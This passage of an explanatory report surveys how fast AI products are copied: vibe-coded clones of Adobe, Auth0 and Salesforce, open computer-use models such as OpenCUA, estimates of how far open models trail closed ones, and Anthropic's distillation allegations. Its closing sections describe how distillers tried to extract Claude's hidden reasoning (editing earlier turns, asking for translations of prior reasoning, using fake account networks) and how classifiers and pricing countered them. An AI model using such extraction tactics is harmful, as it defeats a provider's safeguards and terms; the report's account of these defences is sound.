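Reviewers found that the programs worked, up to a point. Ernie Smith, in Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026), was able to start editing an image within a couple of minutes. The programs were fast and took up tens of megabytes, where Smith was used to hundreds. But the colour pickers and secondary menus were rough, and the page-layout program could not find Smith's fonts until Smith installed an update released minutes earlier. Downes (2026), in *Software is over*, found that the copy of Lightroom, Adobe's program for managing and editing photographs, could not open the raw files from his camera. Opening those files is the reason many photographers have such a program.

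*ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026) tested the suite and found that it could not yet replace Adobe's for most professionals. The photo editor did real work, the illustration program could handle ordinary jobs, and the PDF program was useful for everyday tasks. But the suite had problems with advanced features and with exchanging files with other software, and some functions looked finished only until the testers went beyond a simple demonstration.

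InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones Says They Are “Not Anywhere Close to Ready”* (2026) reports that Thomas projected roughly 100% parity with Adobe within a month, but soon told the forum Hacker News that the project was nowhere near ready. The project's roadmap rated it 45% ready for real work and estimated that full parity would take another 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours. One agent working day and night would need about three to six months. Ten agents could finish in 10 to 17 days if the estimate was right and the work could be split evenly among them.

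The project did not reach parity within the month. On 25 November, *When rebuilding software gets cheap* (Neely, 2026) gave its latest figures as about 76% for breadth of features and 46% for professional readiness. Readiness had risen one point since October, if both figures use the same scale. Meanwhile, *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* (Harper, 2026) reported on 13 October that the project had moved into office software, and by late November ArtCraft claimed to have copied 17 programs. Neely advises readers to treat the founder's numbers with caution, since they come from the people promoting the project. But a developer has little reason to understate readiness, and the pattern fits what the reviewers found. Coding agents add features quickly but take much longer to make them dependable enough for paid work.

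### A copy that passes the original's tests

OccupySaaS, which also began in October 2026, chose targets that are easier to test. Its members say they are developers who lost their jobs to AI, and they publish free replacements for subscription business software. ZeroAuthy imitates Auth0, which handles logins for websites and apps. SalesCompel imitates Salesforce, which keeps records of customers and sales.

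Both originals run on their owners' servers, so there are no program files to take apart, as Tom's Hardware's *Disgruntled software developers start ambitious open-source revolt* points out. The developers work from public documentation and how the services behave. OccupySaaS's *They laid us off. We're rebuilding their SaaS* (2026) describes the procedure. Some contributors write a specification from public material only. AI agents then write the code from the specification, and a human reviews each addition before it goes in. Finally, the developers connect the vendor's own public software kits to the copy. The copy isn't finished until these kits, which Auth0's customers build into their apps, work with it unchanged.

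ZeroAuthy went public on 14 October. Four days later the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, listed it as certified for three parts of that standard after running its own tests against the server. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OccupySaaS baut Auth0 und Salesforce nach* that the software the project lists as working without changes includes seven Auth0 kits and tools. ZeroAuthy supports passwords, Google and Microsoft logins and one-time codes. It lacks passkeys, logins through Apple or GitHub, and SAML, a standard that many large companies use to give staff one login for everything. Its developers advise against using it in a live business.

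SalesCompel is at a much earlier stage. It can create and edit accounts and contacts, and answer simple queries, which is a tiny part of what Salesforce sells.

The movement is also smaller than its slogans suggest. Cornelißen found that a single account had made about 1,200 of ZeroAuthy's nearly 1,300 code changes, with another 66 under Claude's name. This makes the certificate more impressive, but it also makes the product less attractive to a business, which wants to know who will fix security holes in three years, pay for an audit and provide support at night. Cornelißen recommends ZeroAuthy for test environments, where a failure does little harm.

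ZeroAuthy probably matched more of what it set out to match than the Photoshop copy did because an agent could check its own work, using existing tests of whether a login server gives the replies the standard requires. No public test can show whether a colour picker feels right or whether all of a photographer's old files will open properly. A benchmark such as GAIA serves the same purpose for copies of AI agents as the login tests did for ZeroAuthy, and it has the same limits.

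A copier who uses a closed model to write software may need the model's seller only during development. ArtCraft's developers needed Claude to write their programs, but the finished programs run without it, and Anthropic could not disable them by closing an account. Coding agents can also write a better scaffold, a browser tool or the billing software for a hosted service, and these would all keep working if the seller cut off access. The agent built from them would still need a model each time it ran. So coding agents mostly speed up the layers that outsiders could already copy quickly.

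### Copyright

Copyright protects the text of a program, but others can write a different program that does the same thing. Cornelißen explains that European law protects code but not functions, interfaces or file formats. Documentation is protected separately, so copying its wording may infringe copyright, and a service's terms of use can add further limits.

Developers have long used a clean room to stay on the right side of this line. One group studies the original and writes a specification, and another group, which has never seen the original's code, writes the new program. OccupySaaS follows this method and bans leaked code, decompiled programs and anything its members learned in confidence from former employers. ArtCraft's position is less clear. Smith, in Tedium, describes its methods as clean-room techniques, while Rao quotes Ars Technica, which describes "AI-powered reverse engineering"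 used to mimic the look, feel and functionality of Adobe's software. Both descriptions can be true only if the people who examined Adobe's programs stayed apart from the people who wrote the new code. Copying a program's look also raises questions that don't arise when copying an interface that other software uses.

Using AI adds a difficulty that the old method did not have. A human programmer can swear never to have seen the original code, but a model has learned from an enormous amount of code, and outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data to check whether the original was in it. This matters less for Auth0's and Salesforce's private server code than for code that has been public or has leaked.

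Copyright gives an agent company little protection against a copy like OpenManus, whose developers wrote their own version of a familiar loop without access to Manus's code. Copying Manus's leaked instructions would be riskier, since copyright may protect a long set of written instructions. But a developer can avoid that risk by writing new ones.

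## Why did computer use take longer to copy?

Deep Research and Manus did most of their work in text, which any good language model can handle. An agent that operates a computer may have to work from screenshots, and in late 2024 few models did that well. Outside developers built scaffolds almost at once, but they needed about six months to produce an open-weights model as good as OpenAI's first computer-use model.

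### Anthropic's computer use and OpenAI's Operator

Anthropic was the first to launch computer use, in a public beta for developers on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld using only screenshots, while the next-best system scored 7.8%. Claude scored 22.0% when allowed more steps, compared with about 72% for people.

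Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, explained that developers had to provide a computer themselves and send Claude screenshots of it. Anyone with an API key could therefore build a scaffold around the feature from the first day. However, Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes Claude as slow and error-prone at using computers, and recounts how it accidentally stopped a screen recording during a demonstration and lost all the footage.

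OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 for Pro subscribers in the United States. Operator carried out tasks on the web, but the model behind it, called Computer-Using Agent, could also operate a whole desktop. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) compares this model with earlier systems:

| Test | OpenAI's model | Best earlier agent using only screen, mouse and keyboard | Best earlier agent built for the web | People |
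|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (a whole computer) | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena (imitations of common websites) | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager (live websites) | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

OpenAI was barely ahead on browser tasks, where agents built for the web had already equalled its WebVoyager score and come within a point of its WebArena score. Its large lead was over other agents that worked purely through the screen, mouse and keyboard, which is the only method that works on nearly any program.

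### Browser agents appeared within days

Browserbase, a company that sells browser tools to developers of web agents, created the repository for its imitation, *Open Operator* (2025), at 23:36 UTC on the day Operator launched. The project carries a warning that it is "simply a proof of concept". An OpenAI model interpreted the user's request, and Stagehand, Browserbase's own open-source library, operated the web page. Operator's model was not yet available through OpenAI's API, so the copy had to use one of the company's other models.

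The founders of Browser Use, the better-known alternative, had started it about three months before Operator came out. It had 25,000 GitHub stars by the time they launched a hosted version, four days after Operator. Browser Use said users had been asking for one since OpenAI's launch. In the headline of *Forget OpenAI Operator*, Tom's Guide promised a free system that "works brilliantly". Browser Use was an existing rival that benefited from Operator's publicity, so its hosted launch is weak evidence of how long it takes to copy an agent from scratch.

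Browser agents were quick to build because a web page arrives as structured text. The browser keeps a list, known as the DOM, of the page's links, buttons and fields. A scaffold can pass that list to a language model, let the model choose an item by name, and then click the item, so the model never needs to know where it is on the screen.

Desktop programs often offer nothing as convenient. Some provide an accessibility tree, a similar list meant for screen readers, and OSWorld lets agents use it. Anthropic chose the harder test and gave Claude only screenshots, according to its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*.

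### Why the skill is in the model

At each step of a desktop task, the model receives a screenshot and must return an action, such as a click at a given point. OpenCUA, the open project described below, tested its agents on screens of 1920 by 1080 pixels. A button of 80 by 30 pixels covers about 0.1 per cent of such a screen, so a model can understand the task, recognise the right button and still click in the wrong place.

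Researchers call the ability to find the right spot on the screen "grounding". Anthropic trained Claude to count how many pixels the cursor had to move, and called this step critical. The training used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. Claude then applied the skill to other software faster than the company had expected, although getting that far had taken much trial and error.

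An agent also has to recover from its mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those mistakes before they do any harm. If every step is equally risky and independent of the others, its chance of completing a task of n steps is:

P = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

An agent that makes mistakes on 5% of steps and repairs none of them completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. If it repairs half its mistakes, that rises to 60%. A scaffold can help by sending a fresh screenshot after every action, but the model has to detect a mistake, such as opening the wrong menu, and choose how to respond.

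Experience with particular kinds of software matters too. OpenAI tested its model ten times on each task. The model built a shopping list in a to-do app every time but managed to format text in an unfamiliar web editor only four times. It found a suitable concert hall to hire in eight trials when the request gave precise times and pointed to the site's filters, and in three without that help.

In XLANG Lab's tests of July 2025, a basic scaffold did little for models without this training. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5%, and o3, a much stronger reasoner, scored 9.1% with 15 steps and 23.0% with 100. OpenAI's Operator model, which combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning, scored about 31%.

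More elaborate scaffolds did much better. Some used a second model to do the pointing. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results, lists 51.0% for o3 combined with Jedi-7B, a small model trained for grounding. This more than doubled o3's score but required someone to train the second model. Other scaffolds avoided the screen by letting the agent write and run code. Epoch AI found that an agent could complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks with typed commands alone, and could replace much of the clicking with code in another 30%. A high OSWorld score can therefore come partly from programming ability, which many models already had.

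### How OpenCUA trained an open model

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most fully documented attempt to reproduce computer use. It came from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, working with Moonshot AI and several other universities. XLANG Lab also runs OSWorld, but the team kept OSWorld's tasks out of its training data.

The researchers mainly trained models to imitate recordings of people using computers, rather than using reinforcement learning. Their software, AgentNet Tool, ran in the background on each person's own machine and captured the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. The team gave participants a list of about 200 applications and websites and encouraged long tasks that used professional features or several programs. Participants reviewed their recordings before submitting them, and the team then checked every task by hand.

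The released dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps. About 12,000 come from Windows, 5,000 from macOS and 5,000 from Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The team trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 41,428 recordings, but Moonshot AI, which had collected the Ubuntu recordings, agreed to publish only 5,000 of them. Outsiders can therefore reuse the method but cannot exactly repeat the training.

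Turning the recordings into training data took three steps:

1. A program condensed thousands of small signals into a few meaningful actions. A series of key presses became a line of text, for example, and a long mouse movement became part of a click.
2. The program paired each action with a screenshot from just before it. For a click, it went back to before the mouse began to move. Otherwise the pointer would already be on the button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer was.
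3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out the reasoning behind each action. It compared the screens before and after, explained what had changed, recalled earlier steps and planned the next one.

The third step also used people's mistakes. Earlier projects had asked for flawless demonstrations, which gave a model no examples of how to recover from an error. Wang and colleagues kept recordings that contained errors and had Claude identify and explain the wrong steps. They did not train the model to repeat those steps, but it could learn from what the person did next.

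This written reasoning, which another model added to the recordings, made a large difference. A model trained on about 27,000 recordings without it scored 4.4% on OSWorld. A small model trained on the same number of recordings with the full method scored 18.5%. In a narrower test, adding the reflection on errors raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%.

The open copy therefore depended on a closed model during training. The 72-billion-parameter version also learned from 8,000 sessions in which OpenAI's o3, paired with Jedi, operated an Ubuntu machine. Both are forms of distillation, which Anthropic and OpenAI could have made harder by refusing the project access to their models.

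OpenCUA also needed far more computing power than the scaffolds. Training its 7-billion-parameter model took eight days on 128 Nvidia A100 chips, and the largest model used 480. Moonshot AI provided the equipment.

Wang and colleagues published these scores on OSWorld-Verified, with up to 100 steps per task:

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, OpenCUA-32B's starting point | Open | 3.9% |
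| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OpenCUA-72B's starting point | Open | 5.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | Closed | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | Open | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 41.5% |
| OpenCUA-72B | Open | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 61.4% |

The two Qwen models are the best evidence that the skill comes from training. Alibaba had already taught them to read images and text, but they completed almost none of the tasks. OpenCUA's training raised their scores by 31 and 40 points.

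OpenCUA-72B only narrowly beat Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 43.9% when limited to 50 steps. By the time the OSWorld team tested OpenCUA-72B in October 2025, Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5, which scored 16 points higher than the open model.

The open models were unreliable as well. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller OpenCUA model 16 times on each task, from starting points that differed only in details such as the computer's date. It completed 38.6% of the tasks at least once but only 20.1% in a single run. Sometimes it did everything else right but didn't click "Save".

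### UI-TARS and ScaleCUA

UI-TARS was an earlier open model from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. Its main contribution was to use one model for the whole job, from reading screenshots to producing actions, without a separate planner or pointing model. ByteDance published it in January 2025, the same month as Operator. In the later official tests, its 72-billion-parameter version scored 27.1% with 100 steps, about four points below OpenAI's model. With 15 steps, it scored 24.0% against OpenAI's 26.0%. So the first open model came close to Operator's straight away, and the six months went into closing a small gap.

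ScaleCUA, released in September 2025, broadened the training data with examples from six operating systems, including phone systems. Its developers collected the examples using both automated agents and human experts.

### The lag from Operator

OpenAI's launch score of 38.1% for Operator comes from the original OSWorld, while OpenCUA's scores come from a newer version, OSWorld-Verified. Wang and colleagues list another open model, Qwen3-VL, at 38.1% on the newer version. OpenAI's model scored only about 31% on that test, so Qwen3-VL was well ahead of it, even though its score matches OpenAI's launch figure.

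The two versions differ in their tasks, in how they mark answers and in the machines they run on. Some websites had begun to block agents, and others had removed features that a task required. Some of the old marking scripts also rejected correct work. One task asked the agent to double-space two paragraphs, and XLANG Lab decided that the agent should pass whether or not it also changed the blank line between them. The lab mostly changed the marking and left the tasks alone where it could, but even a change in marking can alter the score of an agent that hasn't changed.

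Different step limits also make the scores harder to compare. Steel.dev, which tracks agent scores, lists OpenAI's model at 32.6% on the original test with 50 steps, and notes that the launch score used a different limit. On the new version, the model scored 31.3% with 50 steps. The step limit may explain more of the drop from the launch score of 38.1% than the repairs to the test do, although raising the limit to 100 brought no real gain on the new version.

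The fairest comparison uses OpenAI's model as XLANG Lab re-ran it. Counting from 23 January 2025, the lags are:

| What the copy had to do | First system here to do it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt web tasks like Operator's | Open Operator, with an OpenAI model | Less than a day |
| Match OpenAI's model with any model | Agent S2, an open-source scaffold, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 10 weeks |
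| Match OpenAI's model with open weights | OpenCUA-32B | 6 months |

The second row uses the original OSWorld with 50 steps, where Agent S2 scored 34.5% against 32.6%. Agent S2's score was public by early April. It is below the 38.1% OpenAI reported at launch, so a copy that had to reach that figure would have taken longer.

For the third row, OpenCUA-32B scored 34.8% on OSWorld-Verified, while OpenAI's model scored between 30.5% and 31.4% depending on the run. XLANG Lab published the comparison on 28 July 2025, 186 days after Operator's launch. The OpenCUA team made its code public on 13 August, so outsiders waited closer to seven months. The starting point of this lag is also slightly uncertain, because the lab tested the version of the model that OpenAI later sold through its API, which may differ from the one in Operator in January.

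### Open and closed models in 2026

Computer use has since become a normal part of general-purpose models. According to Yutori, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest official score in August 2026 for a model without extra coding tools, at 86.0%. CodingFleet lists Fable 5 at 85.0%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2%.

The best open-weights score is almost as high. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 84.3% for Qwen3.8-27B, up from 63.9% for Qwen3.6-27B. The new model has 27 billion parameters, and a compressed version can run on a high-end desktop graphics card. Alibaba released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* points out that Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model of similar size, under the same licence.

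The 1.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-27B equals about six of the 361 tasks usually used in OSWorld. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks, or around 36, had serious errors. Fable 5's official score also comes from a single run, and chance can easily move a score by a point or two. So OSWorld-Verified can no longer show which of the two is better. It can still distinguish them from weaker models such as Muse Glimmer, which scores 65.9% in Qwen's comparison.

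Comparing OSWorld-Verified scores from different dates also requires care. Epoch AI found that XLANG Lab had changed about another 10% of the instructions after the July 2025 update, and that about 10% of the tasks relied on live websites.

Training a competitor is also getting easier. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 12 benchmarks behind one interface, with more than 30,000 tasks that a program can check. They replaced OSWorld's virtual machines with lighter imitations that cost much less to run. They also showed that reinforcement learning on the platform improved open-weights models, though they still had to write a separate scaffold for each of 14 model families.

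Longer tasks bring back the gap between open and closed models. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld2.0*, designed their benchmark around long, realistic pieces of work. Steel.dev lists results that they obtained for two models which had been almost level on the older test:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | OSWorld 2.0, whole task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (open weights) | 73.1% | 22.1% | 4.6% |
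| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 72.1% | 33.9% | 9.3% |

Kimi completed about five of the 108 tasks and Claude about ten, so the last column is based on very few successes. Claude also leads on partial scores, by almost 12 points. Neither model is among the newest, and Qwen3.8-27B may do better.

Yuan and colleagues found that clicking was no longer the main problem for the agents they tested. The agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and failed to check their work.

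## How many months behind are the open models?

General models now do web research and operate computers, so a developer deciding whether to hold back a new agent feature needs a more general figure than the lags for Deep Research and Operator. That figure is the time between a closed model's launch and the release of an open-weights model that is about as capable. Most estimates from 2026 fall between two and six months, but they use different definitions of "about as capable" and differ on whether the gap is growing.

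### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weights model and found the most recent date when the best model overall was not clearly better than it. The average lag was four months. Open models were eight points behind on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

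The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "clearly better". Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that lost 19 out of 20 would pass. If Epoch AI had required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the proprietary model's, the lag would have been six months.

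Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and got a lag of 4.4 months. By its fit, closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months. A model that is L months behind a frontier with doubling time D has a horizon shorter by a factor of:

r = 2^(L/D) = 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, which means it completes half the tasks of that length. An open model 4.4 months behind would therefore have a horizon of about seven hours. Mozilla concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks under eight hours and that neither can do tasks over twelve. Those cutoffs are too sharp, because success falls gradually as tasks get longer. The 12-hour figure is also out of date, since the best closed models of autumn 2026 have horizons of about a work week.

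Hugging Face's autumn report of 30 November 2026 put open models two to five months behind closed ones, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The range comes from a composite ranking called AI World. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a simpler calculation. It takes each leading open model and finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite. On that measure, the lag fell from nearly ten months to between about two and three and a half months by June 2026.

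In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose benchmarks that mattered in each. They ran most of the tests themselves, then measured how long open models took to pass each era's first leading closed models.

GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), has two different estimates of how far behind it is, and both can be right because they define the gap differently. Cloutier and colleagues give it a closing time of six months because it passed GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. yaroslavvb gives it a lag of 3.4 months because it was level with the newer GPT-5.4.

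| Estimate | What it compares | Lag | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open model and earlier frontier, day by day | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) | Slightly wider |
| Mozilla | Trends in METR's time horizons | 4.4 months | Narrowing |
| yaroslavvb | Each open model and the first closed model with its score | 2 to 3.5 months | Narrowing |
| Cloutier and colleagues | First closed models of an era and the open models that pass them | 4.8 and 6 months | Narrowing |
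| Hugging Face, via 凤凰网 | Scores in a composite ranking | 2 to 5 months | Not given |

### Is the gap closing?

Mozilla's figures imply that the gap is closing. By its fit, open models' horizons double every 3.9 months, or 0.256 times a month, while closed models' horizons double 0.182 times a month. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' rate. If both rates held, open models would catch up in 0.8 / (0.256 − 0.182), or about 11 months.

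That is a poor forecast. Mozilla describes its computation as a simplified reproduction, and small errors in either doubling time would change the answer a great deal. Open models may also be doubling faster partly because they are behind. Nguyen and Fithian found that early gains in time horizon are easier than later ones, and open models have made those early gains more recently.

Cloutier and colleagues report a steeper trend, in which the catch-up time halves with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up in the reasoning era. In the agent era, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six. 4.8 months is close to half of 8.5, but six months is about 70% of it. Three eras also provide very little data for a trend, and the result depends on which closed model counts as the first of each era.

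Epoch AI, by contrast, found that the open models' lag grew slightly. It averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026.

These results are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match a particular proprietary model, whereas Epoch AI measures how far they are behind the best proprietary models at the time. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, so it had caught up with Opus 4.5, which scored 149.9. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, which scored 156.2, four days earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, three days later.

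Closed models have also been arriving faster. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. At the older pace, the two companies would have released about two models in the 8.5 months that open models once needed to catch up. At the newer pace, they would release about three in the 4.8 months that open models need now. Open models therefore match a given closed model sooner, but by then it is more releases behind the newest one.

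For a developer withholding a feature, the time until an open model is capable enough to support it matters more than how far open models trail the newest closed model. An open model can reach the level of ability the feature needs even if closed models have moved well beyond it.

All these estimates count from a model's release, but closed developers may have had the model for months by then. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that up to 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5. Some models never reach the public, which is one reason Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low.

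### Where Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came level

The strongest evidence for a small gap comes from two Chinese open-weights models of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. These comparisons come from Mozilla and from 凤凰网's account of the Hugging Face report:

| Test | Open-weights model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a command line) | Kimi K3: 88.3 | Sol: 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: 69% | Claude Fable 5: 70%; best model: 74% |
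| FrontierSWE (difficult software repairs) | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Claude Fable 5: 86.6 |
| Finding several facts in a million tokens of text | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work in a command line) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 13% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% |

Kimi K3 was level with the best closed models on ordinary terminal work. It led on a spreadsheet test and on web research, though the top models' BrowseComp scores are now very close. It was behind on GDPval-AA, in which experts grade professional work. Fable 5 led there by 92 Elo points, which means it should win about 63% of direct comparisons with K3.

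Mozilla labels its comparison of K3 with closed models "mostly vendor-run", which matters because a developer can choose the scaffold and settings that suit its own model. The DeepSWE results are better evidence because every model used the same scaffold. Cloutier and colleagues also found K3 ahead of Fable 5 on their composite, but SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable for daily work. They attributed this preference partly to the products Anthropic has built around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks, since a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test.

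Most of these comparisons use closed models from the first half or middle of 2026. On 1 September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic and OpenAI then released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. By November, even Moonshot's improved Kimi K3.1 Pro was reportedly 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on a general index. Mozilla had warned that the gap "resets every release cycle", and its three-point figure came near the end of one.

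The Terminal-Bench-Science results, the most recent in the table, show that open models have caught up unevenly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a light model, not DeepSeek's best, but most of the other open models tested scored below 10%.

### How open developers catch up

A new kind of ability is hardest to produce the first time. Once a closed model demonstrates it, other developers know it is possible and can work out the method from papers, the product's behaviour and one another's releases. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one lab makes an advance, others reverse-engineer it, and the gap closes until the next advance. Open developers can also build on each other's published weights, as OpenCUA did with Alibaba's Qwen.

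More computing power helps, but the open developers have caught up without using as much of it as the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, over eleven times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot released K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and K2.5 scored only two points lower on Epoch AI's index.

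A comparison within one company is more reliable. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and V3.2 a year later. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2 took about a quarter more computation to train but scored 13 points higher, so most of the gain must have come from better methods and data. In particular, V3.2 could reason at length before answering, an ability that developers usually train by reinforcement learning.

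Reinforcement learning is especially useful for agents because a program can check the results of many of their tasks. A developer who can generate thousands of such tasks can keep improving a model without knowing how a competitor trained its own. Larger models also help. Tunguz (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 2.4 trillion parameters, nearly as many as Kimi K3.

Distillation can shorten several of these steps. A developer that wants a model to repair software can send thousands of repair tasks to a stronger model, keep the attempts that work and train its own model to imitate them. It can also ask the stronger model to invent practice tasks, or to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Distillation is an ordinary technique when a company uses its own models or has permission. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in breach of its terms.

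### Anthropic's allegations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were multi-step reasoning, tool use and coding, the skills an agent needs. Moonshot's alleged campaign also targeted computer use.

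Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic said it identified the developers from internet addresses, payment patterns and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It observed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the resulting model. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

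If that account is right, developers can start collecting data for an imitation the day after a launch. They then spend the following months on training, testing and anything they can't get from the data.

Larger accusations followed. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, the company named seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Hacker News. The two Alibaba figures probably overlap. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026),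 adds that one distillation case involved its most capable class of models, Fable and Mythos.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy.

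The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the matter, and in February it also used the allegations to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

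The more serious objection concerns how much distillation contributes. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj urges policymakers to establish this before they restrict models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek conducted less than 1% of the exchanges reported in February, but that share doesn't show how much its models gained from Claude.

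A proper test of how much a competitor's outputs help would train the same model with and without them. Only the accused companies could run it. OpenCUA's published tests suggest that a closed model's outputs can matter a great deal for a particular skill, although Alibaba says it trained Tongyi DeepResearch with outputs from open-source models.

### What the new defences protect

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this data is the text in which Claude reasons before it answers. Distillers want this text because it shows another model how to reach an answer. Anthropic normally gives customers only a summary of it, so distillers try to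 trick Claude into writing it out.

许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes three layers of defence:

1. Access to the reasoning. Customers whose API accounts date from after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with the newest models. Distillers had used such edits to try many ways of extracting the reasoning from one exchange.
2. Detection. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise particular kinds of text, block attempts such as asking Claude to translate its previous reasoning into another language. They wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand.
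3. Cost. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests.

Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. It said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' business. It also said distillers would move to less protected models unless other companies did the same.

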